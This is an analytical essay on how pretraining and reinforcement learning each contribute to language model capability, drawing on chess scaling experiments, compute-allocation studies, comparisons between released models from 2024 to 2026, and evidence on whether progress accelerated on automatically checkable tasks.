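R is pass@1 on moderately hard puzzles, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a reference amount that the researchers set at 10^20 operations. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the score that a model with pretraining loss L reaches after the reference amount of RL. The function g(N,T) is the number of points the model gains each time its RL compute grows tenfold.

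The formula is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute. It approximates the middle of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues used, so it can't hold once a model nears its ceiling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B are the same size but B has trained on about ten times as many games. After the reference amount of RL, A scores 30 per cent and B scores 40. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points to A's score and 6 to B's.

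| RL compute (operations) | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 22% | 28% | 6 points |
| 10^20 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 10^21 | 34% | 46% | 12 points |

Better pretraining helps model B twice. It starts from a higher score, and it gains more from the same increase in RL.

Both effects appear in the real data. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score, which measures how closely the two orderings agree, was 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 at the reference amount. Small differences in loss corresponded to large differences in score. With the fitted values of f, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 nats raises the predicted score from 14 to 24 per cent.

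The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Training on ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to that gain, and using ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which models the researchers included in the fit.

The longest RL run for a 20-million-parameter model could have used at most about 10^19 operations, so the model's score at 10^20 comes from extending the fitted line. Part of the rise from 0.93 to 0.99 may therefore come from assuming that the line stays straight.

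The formula predicted new runs fairly well within the range of the data. When the researchers left out each run in turn and predicted its scores from the other 35, the typical error was about 2 points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those from the smaller models, so extrapolating to larger models is less reliable, even when they are only about three times the size.

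A ceiling can't be estimated from a straight line, but the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for their performance to start levelling off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent, and models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher ceilings. This is the study's most direct evidence that pretraining limits RL, though it comes from ten runs of very small models.

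### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to give up some pretraining to do RL. In the chess study, each token in an RL attempt took about 10 operations per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining. Of those 10, 2 were for generating the token, 2 for checking it against a reference model and 6 for updating the parameters.

Shen and colleagues combined their formula with a Chinchilla-style formula for pretraining loss, and searched for the best split between pretraining and RL at many compute budgets. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent of total compute when the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent when it had 680 million. Pretraining took priority because RL worked poorly when it started from a weak model. As the budget grew, further pretraining lowered the loss by less and less, so moving compute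 to RL became worthwhile.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because scores barely changed near the best split. The upward trend is more reliable, since the whole range of nearly optimal shares rose with the budget. It also appeared directly in the experiments, where the RL share of the best runs among the 20-million-parameter models rose from 5 to 32 per cent.

The answer changes if the developer wants a model that succeeds at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). RL quickly raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same compute used for RL. Pass@16 matters when a program can check each attempt, as with software tests, because the user then needs only one success. Without an automatic check, pass@1 is the better guide, and more RL is the better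 choice by that measure.

### Rare right moves and reinforced wrong ones

In chess, the researchers could also see which moves became more likely during RL. If RL only sharpened existing preferences, it would act like raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, squaring probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and rescaling gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the most likely move gains probability and the other two lose it.

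In a 50-million-parameter model, sharpening the move probabilities by raising them to the best single power accounted for only about 17 per cent of their change after 750 steps of RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, which simple sharpening cannot do.

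RL also reinforced wrong moves more often on hard puzzles. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. By the end of RL, the right move was the most probable, but a different wrong move still had a high probability. Such mixed changes help explain why pass@1 rose so much more than pass@16.

A move with a probability just under 5 per cent isn't really new, because it would appear more than half the time in 16 attempts. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row. If it needs three independent moves, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the model will solve it on average once in 8,000 attempts. RL can therefore make a sequence reliable that the model would almost never have completed, without adding any new moves. Yuan and colleagues found something similar with nested functions.

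During RL, the models considered a wider range of moves and chose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead. They still did poorly on lines of play longer than five moves.

### From chess to language

To check whether the pattern holds for text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text. They then applied the same fine-tuning and RL to 14 versions of the model, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher on maths problems after RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

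This is encouraging, but the models were all the same size, so the test doesn't measure the effect of parameter count. Loss also fell as the number of tokens rose, so it is impossible to tell which caused the steeper gains.

The chess forecasts stop at 10^21 operations, far below the compute used to train leading models. Pretraining Chinchilla took about 600 times as many. Chess models also use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. The researchers advise against using their numbers as predictions for language models, so the split of 20 to 28 per cent doesn't show how much a company should spend on RL today.

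Evidence from other language models suggests that the type of pretraining data matters more than the total amount. Qi and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens of general web text, then trained each on the same amount of mathematical text. RL added 5.9, 4.7 and 6.0 points to their maths scores, with no clear trend. But when they varied the amount of mathematical text instead, the gain from RL tended to grow with it, and RL lowered some scores when there was no such text.

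In chess, all the pretraining data was about the task, so T in the joint law may be better understood as the amount of relevant pretraining data than as the total. This would also explain why Qi and colleagues saw little benefit from general text beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) found a similar dependence in models that act as agents. It applied identical RL to models that had first been trained on a task in different ways. Models that had learned from the results of their own actions as well as from imitating experts finished higher than those that had only imitated experts. Their lead widened during RL on one benchmark and narrowed on others, but never reversed. A better starting model therefore doesn't always gain more from RL, even when it finishes ahead.

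### RL during pretraining

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested how early in pretraining RL can improve a model. It applied RL directly to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved throughout its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RL.

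The earliest successes, between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, were unreliable. Some runs failed to improve when the researchers changed only the random seed, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports the best of four runs. Successful and failed runs had almost the same reward in training, so a developer would have needed a separate test to tell them apart. The pretraining text was also about 20 per cent high-quality mathematics, far more than in a typical collection of web pages.

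On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone helped but did not match fine-tuning. Increasing the base model to 4 billion parameters raised scores both before and after RL, but the gain from RL stayed about the same. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, and RL alone then matched fine-tuning. This supports the idea that relevant pretraining data makes RL more productive.

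The study also offers an explanation for the falling pass@k that Yue and colleagues observed. When RL followed fine-tuning on worked solutions, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, but both rose when RL started directly from the base model. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions a model tries, and that this narrowing is wrongly attributed to RL.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the maths experiments by Yue and colleagues also started directly from base models. The results may differ because *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* stopped at 32 attempts, and a base model may need hundreds to catch up. The paper's early models may also have been so weak that RL had more room to improve everything.

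Starting RL early may also be a poor use of compute. The researchers trained every version until it stopped improving, without holding total compute equal. In the chess study, which did compare equal budgets, cutting pretraining too short in order to leave more compute for RL gave worse results.

A developer could instead combine both kinds of training. The researchers averaged the RL and fine-tuning updates at every step, and got a higher pass@32 than with any other method that used one worked solution per problem. Fine-tuning alone lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average. The combined method avoided this loss, as did RL alone.

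### Why a weak start slows RL and limits the result

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for part of this pattern, using a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. In pretraining, the system learns which features of the data are useful. In fine-tuning and RL, it then learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions from those features. Fine-tuning corrects each decision, though some corrections are wrong, while RL rewards the system only if the whole series is right.

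Small gains in accuracy compound over a series of decisions, as they do over long tasks. A system that guesses at random, and so is right half the time on each decision, gets six in a row right 1.6 per cent of the time. One that is right 80 per cent of the time on each decision does so 26 per cent of the time, so it learns from about 17 times as many of its attempts. RL therefore starts slowly and speeds up as the system succeeds more often. Fine-tuning before RL shortens the slow period. The researchers saw the same effect in a 1-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K.

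Pretraining also sets a floor on the final error, because later training can't recover useful information that pretraining missed. This floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the floor. As pretraining data increased, the errors that remained after very long fine-tuning or RL fell at the same rate.

The strict limit follows from the simplifying assumption that features stay fixed after pretraining. Real RL usually changes the whole model and may improve its features too. This simplified model is more useful for showing that pretraining can affect both how fast RL learns and the level of performance it reaches.

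It recommends spending a larger share of compute on RL when the fine-tuning data contains more errors. The best share doesn't always rise with the total budget, and can switch between rising and falling as the budget grows. The rising share in the chess study may therefore hold only within the range that study covered.

### Why there is no single exchange rate

Pretraining and RL partly multiply each other's effects. In the joint law, f(L) is the benefit of better pretraining that doesn't depend on the amount of RL. But g(N,T), which grows with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, is multiplied by the logarithm of RL compute. More pretraining therefore increases the gain from RL, and vice versa, as long as the pretraining data is relevant and scores have room to rise. On the easiest chess puzzles, the best-pretrained models gained little from further RL because their scores were already close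 to the maximum.

The exchange rate between pretraining and RL therefore depends on the starting point. In the invented example, model A can match model B with more RL, but the amount it needs depends on how much RL both models have already had.

| RL compute used by model B | Score to match | Extra RL compute that model A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 28% | 32 times |
| 10^20 | 40% | about 320 times |
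| 10^21 | 46% | 1,000 times |

Making up for the same difference in pretraining takes 32 times more RL compute in one row and 1,000 times more in another. These figures assume that model A's scores keep rising in a straight line. If model A's highest possible score is below model B's score, no amount of RL will let it catch up.

The same problem arises in dividing the credit for past progress. Suppose a developer goes from model A with 10^18 operations of RL to model B with 10^21, and the score rises from 22 to 46 per cent. If the developer increases RL first, RL adds 12 points and better pretraining adds 12. If the developer improves pretraining first, pretraining adds 6 points and RL adds 18. RL's share of the improvement is 50 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, and neither order is more correct.

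Ho and Berg's estimate of about 10 for the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models therefore depends on the base models of 2024 and the amount of RL they received. If Greenblatt is right that better pretraining amplified RL in 2026 models, the same RL methods now add more capability than they did in 2024, and the old figure would underestimate their effect.

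## What do the leading models released since 2024 show?

The experiments that most cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and RL use small models or games. Released models are far larger, and some pairs serve as natural experiments because a company changed mainly the RL or mainly the pretraining between the two. These comparisons are rough because companies usually change several things at once and rarely disclose how much compute each stage used.

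A full test would take a smaller and a larger pretrained model and train one copy of each with a little RL and another with a lot. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had released models that roughly matched three of these four combinations.

| Pretraining compute | Little RL | Much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Close to GPT-4's | GPT-4o | o1, o3 and probably GPT-5 |
| About ten times more | GPT-4.5 | None known |

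### More RL on a similar base model

OpenAI's video introducing o3 included a graph in which o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1. In a May 2025 Redwood Research analysis, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that more RL, and possibly better RL, accounted for most of o3's improvement over o1.

The base model may have changed a little too between o1 and o3. Greenblatt thought o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1, which isn't much better than o1's base, GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel (2026) state in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of OpenAI's gains. On either account pretraining changed little, so o3's improvement over o1 is good evidence that post-training can produce a large gain by itself.

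It is weaker evidence about RL compute, because OpenAI probably had to build many new training environments for o3. Greenblatt was unsure whether to count that work as algorithmic progress or something else. Ord's estimate of the returns to RL relies on the o1 and o3 charts and credits the whole gain to compute.

Estimates of how much compute the step added also differ. In Ord's illustration, total training compute rose by 9 per cent. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4 had. If pretraining o3's base model took a similar amount, the increase was about 80 per cent.

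A second case is Composer 1.5, a model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5 beat its predecessor on Cursor's internal benchmarks, particularly on hard programming tasks. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining, and that the model scored 47.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line.

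A rough calculation from those two figures suggests that the first Composer's RL took more than 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining, if nearly all of the post-training compute went on RL and that was 20 times what the first Composer had received. The twentyfold increase then raised total training compute by at least 90 per cent. That is a much larger rise than OpenAI's extra RL had required on Ord's numbers, and Cursor still judged it worthwhile.

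Composer 1.5 is the clearest example of post-training with the base model held fixed, but we can't reliably tell from it how much post-training adds. The model also learned to write "thinking tokens" before acting, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, and Cursor chose the internal benchmarks used to measure that improvement.

### More pretraining with little RL

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tests the opposite change. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says the release was widely seen as disappointing. In it, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an informal name for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was smaller and had no extended reasoning mode, so its advantage came from something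 other than long chains of reasoning, such as better data or more practice at programming.

Greenblatt viewed GPT-4.5 more favourably, judging it substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects. He also thought OpenAI had probably not applied RL to it very effectively, because the model has to generate every attempt itself during RL, which is slower and more expensive for a large model. If better pretraining makes later RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments, much of GPT-4.5's value would have appeared only after a proper RL run. The release therefore shows that about ten times more pretraining brought modest visible gains without much RL, but not how large the gains would have been with more RL.

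Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the other very large pretraining run known at the time, and it didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute either. Greenblatt gave several reasons to discount this result. xAI probably had worse algorithms than its main competitors, and public reports may have overestimated the compute. Grok 3 also generated tokens about twice as fast as GPT-4.5, which suggested it was too small for the amount of compute used to train it. A smaller model takes less compute to run and to train with RL, but it loses some of the benefit of the larger pretraining run.

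### GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the hundredfold growth in compute of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the methods developed for reasoning models, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI also thought that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, at about a hundredth of the cost.

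GPT-5 fits this account but doesn't confirm the tenfold saving, because Epoch AI made that rough estimate for reasoning models before GPT-5 was released. The dollar figures are also illustrative.

OpenAI's choice of a smaller base model does not show that a larger one would have been worse value, because OpenAI was also short of time. Applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have needed more experiments and more training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

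The comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The cost of working out how to do the final run presumably offset some of what OpenAI saved on it.

The same pattern held across the industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold each year. In May 2025, Greenblatt wrote that a system trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest algorithms wouldn't be much worse than o3. Both points suggest that better methods contributed more to the gains than larger runs did, but those methods include better pretraining data as well as RL.

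### Grok 4 combined both

xAI came closest to filling the empty place in the table. Grok 4, from July 2025, added a large amount of RL to a base model that was probably Grok 3, and xAI presented the RL as using about as much compute as the pretraining. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 operations. An equal split would mean about 2.5 × 10^26 for each stage. If xAI was counting chip time, the RL would account for fewer than half of the operations, because RL keeps chips less busy.

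Grok 4 was a strong model, but it led for only a month before GPT-5 surpassed it with a smaller training run. The two companies used different algorithms, data and training tasks, so this comparison can't show that Grok 4's extra compute had little effect. Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 is more informative, and it shows that RL was still adding capability at a very large scale. But to judge whether the RL was a good use of the compute, we would need to know how a model with twice Grok 3's pretraining and much less RL would have performed, and xAI never released one.

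### Pretraining grows again

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the emphasis on post-training would be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. After that, scaling up RL is no longer cheap. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or RL environments prevented this.

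Google had never moved as far towards RL as OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel estimate that for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of early 2025, post-training probably took less than 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining. That proportion rose for Gemini 3 later that year but remained small compared with other companies'. Kourabi and Patel say that Google in particular, but also Anthropic and xAI, made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. The investment firm Bridgewater likewise describes Gemini 3 as the first release to make effective use of much more pretraining compute than GPT-4o, with sizable improvements.

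Gemini 3 is the best evidence from 2025 that pretraining was still making models more capable. But o1 had probably already shown that post-training can add a lot of capability even when it uses a small share of the compute.

For its later model Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued pretraining it on text with a lot of code before starting RL. Cursor found that reducing pretraining loss improved performance after RL. This result is useful because it comes from training a commercial agent. It is also consistent with the smaller academic experiments, which found the clearest benefit from extra pretraining on relevant data.

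With Composer 2.5, Cursor went back to improving post-training. *Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, with more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model came third on one index of coding agents, but Cursor didn't disclose the additional pretraining data. Some of the improvement over Composer 2 could have come from that pretraining. Cursor's next project was a significantly larger model, which suggests that the company saw limits to what more RL on Kimi K2.5 could achieve.

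### Claude Mythos

The most discussed case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. A few days earlier, Greenblatt published *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of guesses about the state of the field. He described Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud as a new generation whose gains came substantially from larger or better pretraining. He expected those gains to feel especially large on tasks where RL helps less, whereas progress in 2025 had been concentrated on tasks that suit RL. He also expected the improved pretraining to have "a moderate multiplier effect on the RL".

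Greenblatt first guessed about 10^27 operations for Mythos, then later lowered his estimate to about 5 × 10^26. A commenter on the essay estimated 1.3 × 10^27. Both started from the chips available to a company like Anthropic.

| Assumption | Greenblatt's revised guess | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium 2 chips used | About 167,000 | 300,000 |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 3 months |
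| Share of the chips' peak speed achieved | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Anthropic had access to about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in one group of data centres, and Greenblatt assumed that a third of them went to this run. These calculations show what Anthropic could have done with its hardware, so they are only weak evidence of what it did. If the lower figure is right, Mythos used no more total compute than Grok 4, and much of its performance would come from better methods or a different division of compute between the training stages.

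Mythos was a large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the release, analyses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic included internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Claude Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, scored about 153, and Mythos scored about 161 two months later. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year, so an eight-point gain would previously have taken about six months.

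The "over eight months" in the title comes from Anthropic's fitted trend lines. If the trend breaks at Opus 4.6, the later slope is 4.28 times the earlier one, so two months of progress at the later rate equal 8.6 months at the earlier rate. If it breaks one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the ratio is only 1.86. One new model is too little data to tell which line is right. The essay also mentions an attempt to convert Mythos's score to the public scale, which made the jump look smaller, but the conversion seems to contain errors.

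The cause of the jump is harder to establish. Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", but it withheld the details as sensitive, and the research could have concerned either pretraining or post-training. Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier, larger than the Opus models, which suggests that the gains came from pretraining. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, also suggests this because it was back on the old trend line. If the advance had been an RL method that worked equally well at any model size, Anthropic might have been expected to use it for Opus 4.7 too, though the releases were so close together that it may not have had time.

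Greenblatt's multiplier is still an expectation rather than a measurement. To measure it, Anthropic would have to apply the same RL to the base models behind Opus and Mythos and compare the gains. The public scores cover only finished models, and they would look much the same whether the larger base model only started from a higher level or also gained more from RL. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use in June 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published a compute figure for it.

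### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its next major model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction that pretraining would grow again, but OpenAI gave no amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, covers data and training in about one of its more than 70 pages.

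On the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives Astra a score of 166, compared with 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-4o about 129. Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. This difference between the subjects doesn't show which stage of training mattered more, because RL with automatic checking works well in both.

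Some of Astra's gains probably don't come from longer reasoning. In OpenAI's simulations of a computer-use test, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes.

Pretraining was discussed more publicly for Gemini 4. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, dates the start of the pretraining run to late July 2026 and says it had Google's largest compute budget so far. It also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, called the run its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) already had test results for a finished model on 30 September, about two months later, which is very little time for a record pretraining run followed by post-training. Argon may have come from an earlier or smaller run, so Alphabet's remark may not apply to it.

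Google's Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line. Artificial Analysis attributes the gains to Argon inventing fewer facts and performing better as an agent. But Argon used 2.3 times as many output tokens as Astra to reach the same score, an average of 62,000 per task.

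Google has given differing explanations for its recent AI progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research from the use of AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. However, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that a major factor in its growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

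Both statements could be partly true, since AI can speed up many steps without yet changing the overall pace. Neither shows how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from RL, because "more compute" could mean a larger base model, a longer RL run or more experiments, and AI assistance could improve any stage.

### What else changed between releases

Inference budgets and model size are the most visible confounds. Training data is a less visible one, partly because the output of one training stage often becomes the input to another. Kourabi and Patel describe how companies keep records of earlier RL runs and use them in later training, including midtraining. A new base model may then look better than the old one partly because it has learned from an older model's RL. Anyone comparing the two base models would attribute to pretraining a gain that began in post-training.

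Distillation can hide compute in a similar way. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Leaving it out makes the small model seem to need less compute than it did, but the large model may have helped many other models too, so including all of its compute could overstate the small model's share.

Companies also accumulate RL tasks. OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites for training ChatGPT Agent, often at about $20,000 each, and can reuse them for later models. One public project extracted 21,336 usable programming tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes on the software site GitHub. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. A company that reports ten or twenty times more RL compute has probably also added tasks, and readers can't tell from the compute figure how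 much the added tasks helped.

Companies also choose which models to release, and they may hold back those whose pretraining went badly or whose RL run stopped improving. The gains seen in released models are therefore larger than is typical for both pretraining and RL.

### Which comparisons favour which stage?

The table gives a judgement on each comparison.

| Comparison | Main changes | What stayed similar | What it favours |
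|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Ten times more RL compute; more tasks | Base model, or nearly | Post-training |
| Composer 1 and 1.5 | 20 times more RL; thinking tokens | Pretrained model | Post-training, by an unknown amount |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Less pretraining; much more RL | Developer | Post-training, while RL was still cheap |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | RL scaled up to match pretraining | Probably the base model | Post-training, but its value per unit of compute is unclear |
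| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 | More pretraining and more RL | RL a small share of compute | Pretraining, moderately |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos | Probably a larger model; undisclosed research | Developer | Pretraining, weakly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Probably both stages | Developer | Cannot tell |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | More compute, stage unknown | Developer | Cannot tell |

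The evidence for post-training is stronger, partly because its effect is easier to isolate. Developers can release models made by running more RL on an existing base model, which keeps pretraining fixed. But when they pretrain a new base model, they almost always apply their newest post-training methods too, so outsiders rarely see the effect of pretraining alone. GPT-4.5 was the main exception, and it probably understates the benefit of pretraining because OpenAI did so little RL on it.

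The comparisons that favour post-training also come mostly from 2024 and 2025, when RL took a small share of training compute and a tenfold increase could be cheap. They are good evidence that RL was the better investment then, but weak evidence that it still is for a developer in late 2026 that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining, because its next tenfold increase in RL would cost far more.

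## Do post-training gains extend beyond tasks that can be checked automatically?

Most of the benchmarks behind these comparisons test mathematics, science or programming, where a program can mark the answer. Developers have also done most of their RL in subjects like these. No program can score a model's legal advice or its choice of research topics, so it is harder to tell whether post-training has improved these by as much. Post-training does seem to help with such work, but probably less, and the evidence is much more limited.

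### Tasks, tools and graders

RL needs a great many attempts, each with a score. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a developer might sample 100 to 1,000 attempts at each hard programming task. For 10,000 tasks, that is 1 to 10 million attempts. If people spent ten minutes marking each one, even 1 million would take about 170,000 hours. A suite of software tests can score an attempt in seconds or minutes, and it applies the same standard every time.

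In January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them with training tasks, for Epoch AI's newsletter. They describe an RL environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the system that determines what those actions do. Each task adds a prompt, which sets an objective, and a grader, which scores the result.

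| Environment | Example task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository | Fix a bug | Runs the software's tests |
| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates | Checks the final answer |
| A copy of a Bloomberg terminal | Find five-year growth rates for a list of companies | Compares the figures with the correct ones |
| A spreadsheet program | Make a table of revenue by region | Compares the table with a reference solution |

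Even in programming, an automatic grader checks only part of the job. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the tests, but some are better designed than others. RL that rewards only passing the tests does not reward a model for choosing the better design.

### Where progress accelerated

If RL helps most where answers are checkable, progress should have sped up most on such tests after reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for a change of pace on four metrics:

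- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several sets of maths problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The maths index puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and when a is 1, a model one unit better has a 73 per cent chance. The WeirdML index used the same method, adjusted for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

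The researchers then fitted eight curves to each metric, with y as the score and t as time.

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
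| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data left out of the fit. It fitted the curves to data from the earliest models, measured their forecast errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

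Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three metrics and none on WeirdML. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models had jumped ahead of the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's logarithmic scale, improving twice as fast means that the time horizon doubles in half the time. The factor of two to three is not precise, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics. Epoch AI also separated the two groups of models using hindsight that a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had.

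The factor does not measure the effect of RL alone. Developers increased inference compute, used more RL and began training models to write out their reasoning within the same few months, and the study can't separate these changes.

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating metrics consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers deliberately target and which are well suited to RL. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but this is weak evidence because it is also scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike in recent RL training. If so, automatic scoring isn't enough for rapid gains, and the task must also resemble what developers train on. But the WeirdML index includes only about a year of models from before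 the reasoning era, so a real acceleration might not show up in it.

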